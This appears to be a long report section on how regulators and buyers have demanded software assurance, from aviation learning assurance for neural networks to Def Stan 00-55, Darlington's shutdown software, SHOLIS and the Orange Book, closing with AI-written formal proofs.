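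Full coverage no longer serves any of Rushby's three purposes. It doesn't show that the tests were thorough. It doesn't force anyone to write detailed requirements, because the detail is in the training images. It also doesn't expose unintended functions, because a tendency to mistake a wet road for a runway would be spread across the weights rather than contained in a separate piece of code.

DO-178B and DO-178C allow a developer to propose another method if it serves the intent of the objective it replaces. But the guidelines seldom state that intent. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* criticises DO-178C for giving little or no rationale for its objectives. The developer of a neural network therefore has to work out what an objective was for before it can argue that another method serves the same purpose.

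### Learning assurance and explainability

EASA has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. The developer first defines the conditions the network will operate in, such as weather, light and runway types. It then has to show that its data cover those conditions, that it tested the network on images it had not used for training, and that small disturbances do not upset the results. Finally, it must check that the version installed on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one it trained.

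In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The AI Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law but says future aviation rules must take account of its requirements for high-risk systems, so those requirements will also reach aircraft through EASA's specifications. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation.

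EASA distinguishes two audiences for explanations. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how the network behaves and need records of what it did. Pilots need information they can use in the time available. A pilot with eight seconds to decide whether to trust a runway detection might benefit from an outline of the runway on the camera image, but not from a ranking of pixels by their influence on the detection. Manufacturers could test such a display by planting errors in a flight simulator, but most vendors of hiring or lending tools have no equivalent equipment.

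Learning assurance is still mainly a process requirement, but it includes some tests that a network can fail. Its weakest point is probably the claim that the data cover the operating conditions. A developer can count images only in the categories it thought of, such as rain or dusk. If it never considered runways partly covered by sand, it would not notice that the data contain none.

### What a proof can show about a small network

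For some networks, a developer can do better than testing. Here is a tiny invented network that compares two readings of an aircraft's angle, x and y, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − x)

The output is h₁ + h₂, and a high output is a warning that the sensors disagree. Suppose the specification requires that the output never exceed 1.2.

The quick method follows the range of possible values through the network. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but does not prove the property, because the method does not account for h₁ and h₂ being unable to both be large.

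The exact method splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, then h₂ is zero and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, then h₁ is zero and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every pair of readings, so the output never exceeds 1.2. Testing individual pairs could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

DO-178C's formal methods supplement could accommodate both approaches. As Rushby describes it, an analysis may raise false alarms but must not miss errors. The quick method raised a false alarm here, but it would never approve a network that breaks the rule. The supplement also requires the mathematical model to represent the real software conservatively, so a proof has to allow for how the aircraft's computer rounds numbers.

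Neural networks are hard to verify because there are so many cases to cover. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Good tools rule out most cases without examining them. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University used a tool called Reluplex on experimental networks of this size that advised unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved several properties, such as one about the advice a network gives when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and found inputs that violated others. They also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. Later tools handle larger networks.

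The collision networks were also suitable because they had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could write the desired behaviour as a formula. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a runway". For an image network, researchers usually prove a narrower property, such as that no slight change in pixel brightness in one particular photograph would alter the network's answer. Such a proof provides little assurance about how the network will classify other photographs.

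Rushby describes another way to use proof without verifying the complicated component. A simple monitor checks the component's outputs and raises an alarm if they break a safety rule, and other systems then ignore the component. He was writing about ordinary software, but the method suits neural networks because the monitor can check an output without tracing how the network produced it. For example, a monitor could reject any detected runway that does not match the airport map. Such a monitor could be short enough to meet every Level A objective and perhaps to be proved correct.

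When the alarm sounds, the aircraft loses the function, perhaps unnecessarily, so a monitor works only where the crew or another system can take over. The monitor also enforces only the rules that somebody wrote. A limit on the total nose-down movement might have stopped MCAS, but the engineers would have had to foresee that MCAS could activate more than once.

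## Two authorities that demanded mathematical verification of software

Aviation regulators accept mathematical proof as evidence about software, and DO-178C has a supplement on how to use it, but developers may rely on tests instead. Around 1990, two other authorities made mathematical verification compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) required it in Defence Standard 00-55, which governed the safety-critical software in equipment it bought. Canada's nuclear regulator withheld a licence from the Darlington power station in Ontario until the owner had checked the shutdown software against a mathematical specification.

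The MoD dropped its standard in 2005, although the best-known project to follow it had gone well. The Canadian utility met the regulator's demand and later redesigned the software to make it easier to maintain.

### What the British standard demanded

In 1986 a report from a British government advisory council raised public concern about software in safety-critical uses. In *Safety Management*, an article from the MoD's naval procurement staff, Geary (1991) describes 00-55 as part of the response, meant to reduce the risk from flaws in specifications and designs. The MoD preferred to adopt international standards, but a defence minister told Parliament that no adequate one existed for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, 1989).

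The MoD issued a draft in May 1989 and an interim standard in April 1991. Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, lists what the interim standard called for:

- a formal specification, which states in mathematical notation what the system must do
- formal proof, at the level of both the specification and the code
- static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to check how information flows through it and how much time and memory it uses
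- verification by a fully independent team
- formalised systems for managing safety and quality.

The standard also restricted the choice of programming language, because some common features make programs very hard to analyse. Suppliers could use SPARK, a cut-down version of Ada that leaves out features such as pointers and recursion. SPARK programmers add comments stating what each part of the program should do, and a tool works out what someone must prove to show that it does.

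Suppose a program must sound an alarm exactly when the wind exceeds a limit. It calculates Margin = Limit − Wind and then sounds the alarm if Margin < 0. The tool works backward from the specification, replacing each variable with whatever the program assigned to it, until it reaches this statement:

Limit − Wind < 0 exactly when Wind > Limit

Adding Wind to both sides of the first inequality proves this statement for every possible wind speed. Engineers call such a statement a verification condition.

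Now suppose Wind and Limit each lie between 0 and 100, and the programmer declared the same range for Margin. The tool adds a second condition, that Limit − Wind never falls below 0. This is false whenever the wind exceeds the limit, so the proof fails. The failure shows that the program would stop with an error just when it should sound the alarm.

Most of 00-55 was a process requirement, but a proof, unlike the minutes of a review meeting, is evidence about the program itself.

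The obvious way for a supplier to avoid the standard was to argue that its software was not safety-critical. A companion standard, 00-56, set out the hazard analysis used to decide whether software was safety-critical. Geary describes arguments over borderline systems between people mainly concerned with cost and schedule and people mainly concerned with preventing accidents.

### How industry reacted

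Hansard records that in April 1989 the minister left the consultation to settle how far formal methods (mathematically rigorous ways of specifying and checking software) would be mandatory. According to Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, several defence companies then tried to persuade the MoD to withdraw the draft, arguing mainly that the technology was not ready for so much formality. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods*, describe a wider dispute at the time, in which sceptics reportedly thought the methods were too costly to be of much use, if any.

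In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) remembers industry representatives queuing up at the launch event to say that the standard could not work, without proposing another way to improve software. Amey suspects that managers took advice from their best programmers, whose status depended on their skill with existing methods. This is speculation, but it would explain how companies could sincerely object to the standard without having tried what it required.

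The MoD went ahead and made the interim standard mandatory for a new system called SHOLIS.

### SHOLIS

SHOLIS advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land in the current conditions. The British company Praxis Critical Systems wrote its software in 1996 and 1997. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues say they believe SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 standard.

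The program had about 14,000 statements and 13,000 declarations. Its engineers wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and carried out about 150 proofs on it, which filled 500 pages. One purpose was to show that the system would warn the crew when conditions were outside the limits and give no warning otherwise. Software helped with these proofs, but people wrote the main steps and omitted some of the detail, so an assessor had to read them.

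For the code, the tools generated about 9,000 verification conditions and proved 76% of them automatically. Engineers used an interactive tool to prove nearly all of the remaining 2,200 or so. Some of the exceptions depended on formal descriptions of hardware that nobody had supplied. Praxis proved that the most critical code met its specification. For the rest, it proved only that the code could not crash through errors such as division by zero, and used static analysis to show that this code could not interfere with the critical parts.

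*Fault Breakdown*, a summary of the project's figures, gives the share of all faults that each activity found and the share of total effort it took. The table lists the five activities that found the most faults, excluding a miscellaneous category, and adds the ratio of the two shares.

| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
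| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.25% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Proof of the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Tests of individual units | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

All the proof work took 7% of the effort and writing the specification took 5%, while unit testing took 25%. *SHOLIS Analysis* adds that the proofs needed less work than expected.

Proof of the specification has better ratios partly because it came first, when there were still many faults to find. It also caught faults before anyone had written code based on them, when they are easier to fix. The case for proving the code is weaker. Amey considers SHOLIS good evidence for abandoning comprehensive unit testing on such projects, but unit tests found three times as many faults as code proof, and the figures do not show whether the proofs would have caught those faults.

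By 2004, according to Amey, users had reported no errors from sea trials or early deployment. Acceptance tests had found a few problems outside the formal specification. One concerned a requirement, which Z cannot express, that the system keep working while someone replaces a circuit board.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in formal methods. Amey, Chapman and three of the SHOLIS paper's four authors worked for Praxis, and Thomas co-founded the original company. Chapman does describe one failure, in which a team building a control system chose SPARK to satisfy a regulation but wrote the software in another style, planning to convert it after testing. The code broke SPARK's rules, and the late changes slowed the project badly. The resulting system lacked the property the regulation was meant to ensure and did not meet its requirements.

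### From proofs to safety cases

The second issue of 00-55, dated 1 August 1997, covered more software than the first. The 1991 title referred to "safety critical" software, while the 1997 version applied to all safety-related software in defence equipment, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry. Jones and Thomas report that the second issue kept the requirement for formal methods and included several examples from SHOLIS. It also had clauses on choosing methods, reusing software from earlier projects, and a software safety case, according to the contents list at Intertek Inform. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

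Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, explains that a new issue of 00-56 in 2005 stopped mandating specific processes and instead required a safety case, in which suppliers justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. This gave suppliers more flexibility, especially if they used off-the-shelf components. For example, a company that sells the MoD an existing radio cannot easily write a formal specification for code it finished years ago, but it may have good records of how the radio has performed. The MoD declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005.

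The MoD then had trouble telling suppliers what a good argument about software looked like. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues observe in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that the lack of guidance affected many projects. They cite the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, where officials struggled to determine whether the engine and cockpit software was safe. The MoD had ordered eight in 1995 but could not clear them for normal flying when they arrived in 2001, because the contract had not required analysis of the avionics software to British standards. A contract that demanded analysable code would have exposed the problem before the MoD paid, though proof would not necessarily have solved it.

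In 2009, Menon and colleagues wrote guidance for the MoD that allowed a supplier to leave a gap in the evidence if closing it would cost far more than it was worth. This rule is sensible, but it lets suppliers and officials argue on every project about which gaps qualify.

Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, calls the hoped-for guidance "elusive" and notes that the obsolete standard had remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The MoD wanted clarity and consistency, so it reissued 00-55 in December 2014. The new version covers "programmable elements", which include complex electronics as well as software. According to Jones and Thomas, it recommends civil standards, including DO-178. The MoD was therefore more prescriptive again than when it had only set a goal, but it no longer imposed its own rule that suppliers prove their software correct.

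### Darlington

Each Darlington reactor has two independent shutdown systems, which stop the reactor when measurements such as pressure leave the safe range. In 1982 the utility, Ontario Hydro, decided with the regulator's agreement to put all of these systems' decision-making in software. No Canadian reactor had done this before, and nobody had settled how the regulator would judge the software. According to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired employee of the utility, the programs had 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal.

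By 1987 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had concerns about the software. It turned to a method developed by the computer scientist David Parnas and others. Parnas, Asmis and Madey explain in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* that the aim was to compare a program's behaviour systematically with the engineering specification. The method uses tables, which engineers can read without learning much new notation.

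Here is an invented requirement for one measurement, pressure in megapascals. The middle row stops the signal from flickering on and off when the pressure hovers near the limit.

| Pressure | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| 10.0 or above | On |
| Above 9.8 but below 10.0 | Leave as it was |
| 9.8 or below | Off |

Each table must pass two checks before anyone looks at the code. The rows must cover every possible pressure, and no two rows may overlap. If the last row said "below 9.8", the table would not specify what to do at exactly 9.8.

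Someone then reads the code and writes a second table of what it actually does. Suppose this is the result:

| Pressure | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| Above 10.0 | On |
| Above 9.8, up to and including 10.0 | Leave as it was |
| 9.8 or below | Off |

The tables disagree at exactly 10.0, where the requirement is to switch the signal on but the code leaves it unchanged. Tests at 9.5, 9.9 and 10.3 would have passed. In real software the two tables may use different variables, and a single output may depend on several pieces of code, so the engineers have to combine and rewrite tables until they can compare them.

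*Qualification of PVS for systematic design verification* (Lawford, 2015) describes how this was done at Darlington. The tables for the requirements and the code were put into spreadsheets, and an independent team transformed them by hand to show that they were equivalent. Others reviewed the transformations extensively so that one person's mistake could not hide a fault. Although a computer did not check the argument, this was still verification of the code against a mathematical specification.

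The regulator approved the first licence in 1990, about three years after raising its concerns. It was satisfied that the software would operate safely, but not that anyone could maintain it, because a small change to the code could mean redoing a large amount of work by hand. The regulator therefore licensed the system for a fixed number of years, on condition that the utility redesign the software.

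For the redesign, the utility made verification part of development. Engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start, designed the software to match them, and used a theorem prover called PVS to help check the software against the tables. One of the new systems had 84 inputs and 27 outputs. The first verification had established that one version of the software was correct. The licence condition also led to software that engineers could change and verify again at a reasonable cost.

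### Sizewell B

The British reactor Sizewell B shows how expensive verification can become when it starts late. It was the first reactor in the UK with a programmable primary protection system. The American company Westinghouse wrote the system's software, about 100,000 lines, without a formal specification. The nuclear regulator then decided that the software needed formal verification.

Jones and Thomas report that engineers in Britain translated two specification documents into mathematics by hand and used an analysis tool called MALPAS to compare the result with the code. The work ran from January 1989 to 1993 and cost £7 million, and more than 80 people worked on it at its peak. In its own review, the operator blamed the high cost largely on the translation and concluded that project teams should plan for verification while they are still designing the system.

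### Why the licence worked and the standard faded

SHOLIS is evidence that proof was not too expensive for new software of moderate size, since proof took a small share of the project's effort. This weakens the simplest explanation for the fate of 00-55, which is that proof cost too much. Lockheed even saved money on another military project. It wrote most of the mission computer software for its C130J transport aircraft in SPARK, and reported spending 80% less than it had budgeted for MC/DC, the coverage testing that DO-178B requires at Level A. Chapman gives part of the credit to Lockheed's mature development process and its formal requirements. Lockheed did no proofs before those tests, so the savings came from static analysis of information flow.

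Proof can cost much more for intricate code. A team in Australia needed about 20 person-years, including time spent building some of the tools, to prove the correctness of seL4, an operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines. Proof can also cost more when a supplier has already written the program, as at Sizewell B. Cost is probably a better explanation for the MoD wanting a different rule for off-the-shelf products than for resistance to proof in new ones.

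Jones and Thomas think the most important difficulty in early projects was that few people in the companies knew enough theory. Praxis found that computer science graduates could start reading a formal specification after five days of courses, but learning to write a good one took practice alongside experienced colleagues. IBM used Z for years on a major product and published figures suggesting that it helped catch more problems early. But by 2011 little trace of Z remained at IBM's laboratory, apparently because its supporters had moved on and less sympathetic managers had taken over.

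Poor tools are a less convincing reason for abandoning the standard, because they were improving quickly. About eight engineers shared one server on SHOLIS. By 2000, according to Chapman, a company could cheaply give each engineer at least ten times that computing power and rerun the entire proof overnight. The MoD withdrew the requirement five years later.

The nuclear cases suggest that enforcement mattered more. A reactor of Darlington's size can produce about 640 million kilowatt-hours a month, so at an assumed price of four cents per kilowatt-hour, each month without a licence costs the owner about $26 million. Even a large team of engineers comparing tables costs little by comparison. The utility also didn't have to persuade customers, and no rival could open the same station without doing the work.

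The MoD wrote 00-55 and was also the customer. If it insisted on proof, it might have to pay more and wait longer for its equipment, and a supplier could warn it of this during negotiations. It could get what it wanted by writing a demand into the contract, as it did with SHOLIS. The Royal Air Force similarly required extra static analysis of the C130J's software. But the MoD had to make that choice again for each project, and it left the demand out for the Chinook Mark 3.

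Withholding a licence has drawbacks. The Canadian regulator made its demand after the utility had written the software, so the work was slow and the result hard to maintain. A regulator that blocks a finished power station also comes under pressure to give in. Darlington's conditional licence was a useful compromise because it let the reactors run while the regulator kept its power to refuse the next licence.

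The last explanation, that 00-55 prescribed a method when it should have set a goal, has some merit. Ladkin, in *The Use of Formal Methods*, imagines a company that gives the verification work to a summer intern. She may misstate the requirements or misuse the tool, and the company may later change the design she checked. The company could still claim to have used formal methods, and an inspector with a checklist might accept that claim.

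But the Canadian regulator also followed a particular method, and it worked, while the MoD's goal-based standard left officials unsure what evidence to accept. Ladkin proposes a middle course of requiring particular results without naming the technique. The developer would have to write an unambiguous specification and check it for consistency. It would then have to show that the design meets the specification, that the source code meets the design, that the code on the processor matches the source, and that errors such as division by zero cannot cause dangerous failures. An assessor could fail a product on any of these points, regardless of who did the work or which tool they used.

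Suppliers have resisted even when proof was feasible. Jones and Thomas write that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory for the most critical software under IEC 61508, an international safety standard. Before NATS, the British air traffic control company, ordered a new system, Thomas attended a meeting there at which someone objected that if the regulator were given formal proofs, it might always demand them in future. Companies that expect this have a reason not to show what they can do, which makes it harder for a regulator to learn what it could reasonably require.

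### How AI changes the cost of proof

AI systems can now write many of the proofs that used to need a specialist. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which automates less of the proving. On a narrower set of Dafny tasks, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

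Most of those programs were short, but AI has since worked on larger ones. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on the Lean proof checker, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original.

A model that makes mistakes can still write proofs safely, because the proof checker rejects any proof with a gap in it. On SHOLIS, people had to deal with the roughly 2,200 verification conditions that the tools could not prove. A model could now attempt them overnight, and engineers would need to look only at the ones it failed to prove, some of which would be due to real faults in the code. This weakens the objections about cost and the shortage of specialists, but it does not give a purchaser any more reason to enforce its own rule.

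Automating proof will save less work where the difficulty lies in the specification. Proof was only 7% of the effort on SHOLIS, so automating it would have saved at most that much, unless Praxis had also used the proofs to replace some of the testing. At Sizewell B the laborious step was translating English documents into mathematics. A model could draft that translation quickly, but a proof checker cannot establish that it means the same as the English, so someone who understands the reactor still has to read it. A model that writes both the specification and the proof could also make the proof easier by specifying too little, much as Ladkin's intern might do by accident.

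AI-written proofs do not supply a specification for the behaviour of a large language model. Darlington's engineers could state, for every pressure, whether the reactor should shut down. Nobody can do the same for a model that scores job applications, because they would have to list every possible application and its right score. A developer can, however, specify the ordinary code around the model. The company selling the hiring tool could prove, for example, that its software never sends a rejection email before a recruiter has released it, and an assessor could rerun that proof without knowing how the model produced the score.

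## The US security criteria that asked vendors for verified designs

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense tried to change a whole market, while Britain's Ministry of Defence and Canada's nuclear regulator made their demands of one supplier at a time. The department wanted manufacturers to sell secure computers as ordinary products, so it published graded security criteria, tested products against them at no charge, and encouraged its agencies to buy the ones that passed. To earn the top grade, a vendor had to prove mathematically that its design enforced a security policy. The criteria were part of a purchasing policy that private buyers were free to ignore.

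### Why ordinary file permissions were not enough

In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once, which was a problem for armed forces whose staff held different security clearances. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1972 report to the Air Force, which found that testers who tried to defeat the security of existing systems had always succeeded. The report estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because people with different clearances could not safely share a computer.

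Many systems let users decide who could see their files. Suppose Alice, who has a Secret clearance, runs a game written by Bob, who has none. The game runs with Alice's permissions, so it can quietly copy her Secret file into a file that Bob can read. The permission checks, working as designed, allow this even though Alice never agreed to share the file.

The usual answer was to add mandatory rules that users cannot waive. In the best-known model, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, every user and every file has a level. Write L(u) for the user's level and L(f) for the file's level:

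- A program may read a file only if L(u) ≥ L(f).
- A program may write to a file only if L(f) ≥ L(u).

The second rule stops the game, because it is running at Alice's Secret level and Bob's file is Unclassified.

### The classes from C2 to A1

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book after its cover, sorted systems into seven classes. Class D was for systems that did not qualify for any other class. Each higher class added requirements to those of the class below. The counts in the table come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* and include repeat evaluations of some products.

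| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each individual does | 32 |
| B1 | Mandatory rules based on security levels | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A protected core simple enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
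| A1 | A formal specification of the design, and proof that it fits the policy | 4 |

An A1 system was essentially a B3 system with stronger evidence. The vendor had to write a formal top-level specification covering each operation available to a program, then use an approved verification tool to show that the specification was consistent with the security model.

For such a proof, the designers can first show that the system obeys both rules when it starts. They then show, for each operation, that if the system obeys the rules before it, the system still obeys them afterwards. Suppose one operation raises a file from Unclassified to Secret. If Bob has the file open at that moment, he is now reading a Secret file, so the proof fails. The designers would have to change the operation so that it first closes the file to Bob.

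The proof covered only the design, so a programmer who typed "≤" instead of "≥" in the code would create a serious security hole without affecting the proof. Early drafts of the Orange Book had a class A2 that also required proof of the code, but the drafters removed it because nobody could yet prove the code of a whole system. On one project that proved its code, specialists verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, a 50,000-line system would have taken between 33 and 100 person-years. Heiser and Elphinstone describe seL4 as the first operating-system core with a complete formal verification of its implementation.

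Critics thought proving only the design was nearly worthless. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, wrote in 1985 that a program with a verified design was "unworthy of trust" until someone had shown that the running program implemented it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs of the code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design. The British SHOLIS project later gave Neumann some support, since proving its specification found far more faults for the effort than proving its code.

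The security policy could have gaps too. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest level. All the levels are then equal, so both inequalities always hold, and Bob can read everything. McLean argued that System Z would satisfy Bell and LaPadula's central theorem. MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether this refutes the model, but it shows that the policy must also restrict who can change the levels.

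The rules also did not stop every leak. A program with access to a Secret file could signal to an Unclassified program by locking and unlocking something they shared, sending one binary digit each time. At ten digits a second, a page of 2,000 characters would take about 27 minutes. Developers found they could not remove all such channels without badly slowing the computer, so they tried to make the channels too slow to be useful.

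### What the government offered vendors

*New vistas on info-system security* describes the bargain the government and industry reached in 1980. Companies would pay to develop secure operating systems, and the government would evaluate them free of charge. If a product passed, the company could sell it to government agencies without further qualification. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), evaluated the products and published the ratings.

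The center's staff expected vendors to begin at C2, add mandatory rules to reach B1, which they called "training wheels", and move up as demand grew. They also assumed that commercial customers would want mandatory rules.

By October 1990 the center had rated only 20 systems, according to *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter from the National Academies' 1991 report on computer security. Thirteen were rated C2 and three B1. Only one, Honeywell's SCOMP communications processor, had an A1 rating, which it received in 1985. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, received an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

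### How evaluation held products back

The center was completing about five evaluations a year by 1990. Vendors typically took three to six years to develop and release a product, and ratings often appeared so late that newer technology had already replaced the product. A member of the center's staff told the National Academies' committee that the center did not speed things up.

Unclear wording caused much of the delay. Schaefer, who was the center's chief scientist and helped write the criteria, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that even the writers disagreed about what some of the terms meant. When a vendor asked how a requirement applied to its product, an official interpretation could take from weeks to years. Meanwhile the vendor had to choose an architecture, and a wrong guess would be very expensive to correct. Interpretations also tended to add requirements,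 a tendency people in the field called "criteria creep". One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

IBM's RACF, an add-on for mainframes, was one of the first products to have trouble meeting the criteria. A 1982 draft had named it as an example of C2, but in 1984 the center gave it only a C1. Two insiders give different reasons. Lipner remembers that the discussion centred on RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. Schaefer remembers that IBM let customers switch off the record of users' actions.

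### Digital's VAX Security Kernel

Digital Equipment, then a leading maker of minicomputers, conceived its VAX Security Kernel in 1981. A security kernel is a core of software that controls every access to data, so the rest of the system does not have to be trustworthy. Digital's kernel ran beneath ordinary operating systems and isolated them from one another on a shared machine. A feasibility study in 1982 was favourable, a research prototype was running by 1984, and full testing with outside users began in late 1989. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 without having sold any copies.

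The technology seems to have worked. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote its builders as saying that it was "capable of receiving an A1 rating" and that the outside tests were highly successful. But the kernel contained almost 50,000 executable statements, and the builders had not finished the formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long.

Lipner, who managed the group responsible, decided to cancel the kernel mainly, he said, because too few customers would buy it, although some of his colleagues thought there were enough. The US State Department's export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies. The government restricted these exports because secure computers in hostile hands would make its own spying harder. The controls would have left Digital with a smaller market in which to recover its costs than it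 could reach with a less secure product.

The kernel was also out of date. To save development time, its builders had left out support for Ethernet, the technology for connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained. It was designed for a VAX computer that was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer models. Many customers no longer wanted a shared machine, because each employee now had a workstation. Digital had plans to address these problems, but Lipner did not believe sales would repay the cost.

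These reasons are connected. The kernel took eight years partly because it was built to pass an A1 evaluation. Supporting Ethernet could have attracted more customers, but it would also have delayed the kernel further and given its builders more to verify.

Honeywell's experience suggests that Lipner was right about demand. SCOMP got its A1 rating but sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so the company dropped the formal work and aimed for B3. As a hypothetical example, if the B3 version would have earned $10 million before development costs, the proof could have added about $500,000, enough to pay only a few specialists for a year or two.

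### What agencies asked for and what they bought

Government agencies were supposed to be the reliable customers in this market. The National Academies' committee collected 30 federal requests for bids from 1989, ten from defence organisations and 20 from civilian agencies. Five had no security requirements. Thirteen required bidders to follow the government's security standards, but three of the five defence requests in that group did not specify an Orange Book class. The sample is small and covers only agencies' initial requirements, which they often relaxed later.

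Vendors could object that a strict requirement limited competition. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming products were available. Schaefer describes a procurement officer who rejected a B2 requirement because only one product, Honeywell's Multics, could meet it in time. A company that invested early in a secure product could therefore find that agencies were not allowed to require that level of security because no competitor offered it.

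Other agencies asked for more than they needed. Many specified A1 in contracts for systems whose users all had clearance for nearly everything on the machine, and at least one asked for an A2 rating, which did not exist, so that its system would not become obsolete. Yet Schaefer could not persuade the center's own director and most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product on the center's list.

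Agencies also bought products before anyone had rated them. The software company Sybase spent about five years building a database to B1 requirements and released it in February 1990. The Air Force adopted it for a system that managed military airlifts before the center had finished the criteria for evaluating databases. Sybase made the sale based on its own claims, so there was little commercial reason to wait for a rating.

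A simpler requirement had more effect. A 1987 directive, known as "C2 by '92", required federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 controls by 1992 on multi-user computers that held classified or sensitive data. By Lipner's figures, vendors completed 24 evaluations of all classes from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998. Eventually, agencies found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that lacked a C2 evaluation.

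Even this success had limits. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT in 1996 was valid only for a computer with no network connection and with its floppy drives disabled. An agency that connected the rated product to a network would no longer have the configuration that the evaluators had examined.

### Did the evaluators or the buyers fail?

Schaefer blames slow and overcautious evaluations for driving vendors away. He defends the small number of fixed classes because purchasing officers needed something simple to specify. Lipner sees a deeper problem. He thinks neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes the Orange Book required, and the government was too small a market to make vendors build differently.

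There is good evidence that the criteria did not fit private buyers' needs. Banks worried less about someone reading their data than about someone altering it, while the higher classes were designed mainly to keep military secrets. Most companies had no equivalent of Secret and Top Secret, so they had little use for rules based on classification levels. Some military users disliked the rules too. Lipner cites an experiment in which a military message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable.

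MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which development and evaluation made secure products expensive and late. Agencies then waived their requirements and bought something cheaper and more modern, which kept sales of secure products low and raised the cost per copy further. This account is consistent with both the delays Schaefer describes and the lack of customers Lipner describes.

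SCOMP sold badly even though it had its A1 rating by 1985, before most of the delays that Schaefer describes. Honeywell's estimate of 5% is even more informative. B3 and A1 systems enforce the same mandatory rules, so customers' dislike of those rules cannot explain why they would pay so little for the proof. Faster evaluation might have saved some products, but it probably would not have created many buyers for verified designs.

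It is less clear how much difference stricter purchasing rules would have made. Vendors did respond to "C2 by '92", when agencies across the government asked for the same thing. But most vendors could meet C2 by improving systems they already sold, whereas A1 usually meant designing a new one. Digital would have had a much stronger reason to finish its kernel if agencies had placed firm orders for a large number of A1 systems in 1984, but the government's bargain with industry included no such orders.

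### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Other countries set up their own schemes, and vendors had to pay for a second evaluation to sell in Europe. The Common Criteria, which governments agreed in 1999, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. Under the Orange Book, a simple device with few features could not earn a top rating, however thoroughly its maker had verified it. The Common Criteria let a buyer or vendor choose security features separately from the level of assurance, which is the degree of confidence that the features work. Schaefer considers the new scheme "swollen and confusing" because buyers have to compare a huge number of slightly different combinations.

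Paperwork remained a problem under the Common Criteria. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains why evaluators had come to depend on documents. They could not test a complex system exhaustively or verify all of its code, so they looked for signs of careful development. As a result, if two products were identical, the one with less documentation would probably get the lower rating.

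Even for C2 and B1, evaluators in the 1980s insisted on more design documentation than the Orange Book called for, and vendors hired people to write it. The developers did not use it to build the product, so it could not prevent mistakes in the code. In *Musings on a Book of Orange*, Faigin (2013) makes the same complaint about the Common Criteria, arguing that vendors wrote the documents after the fact, which "doesn't improve assurance".

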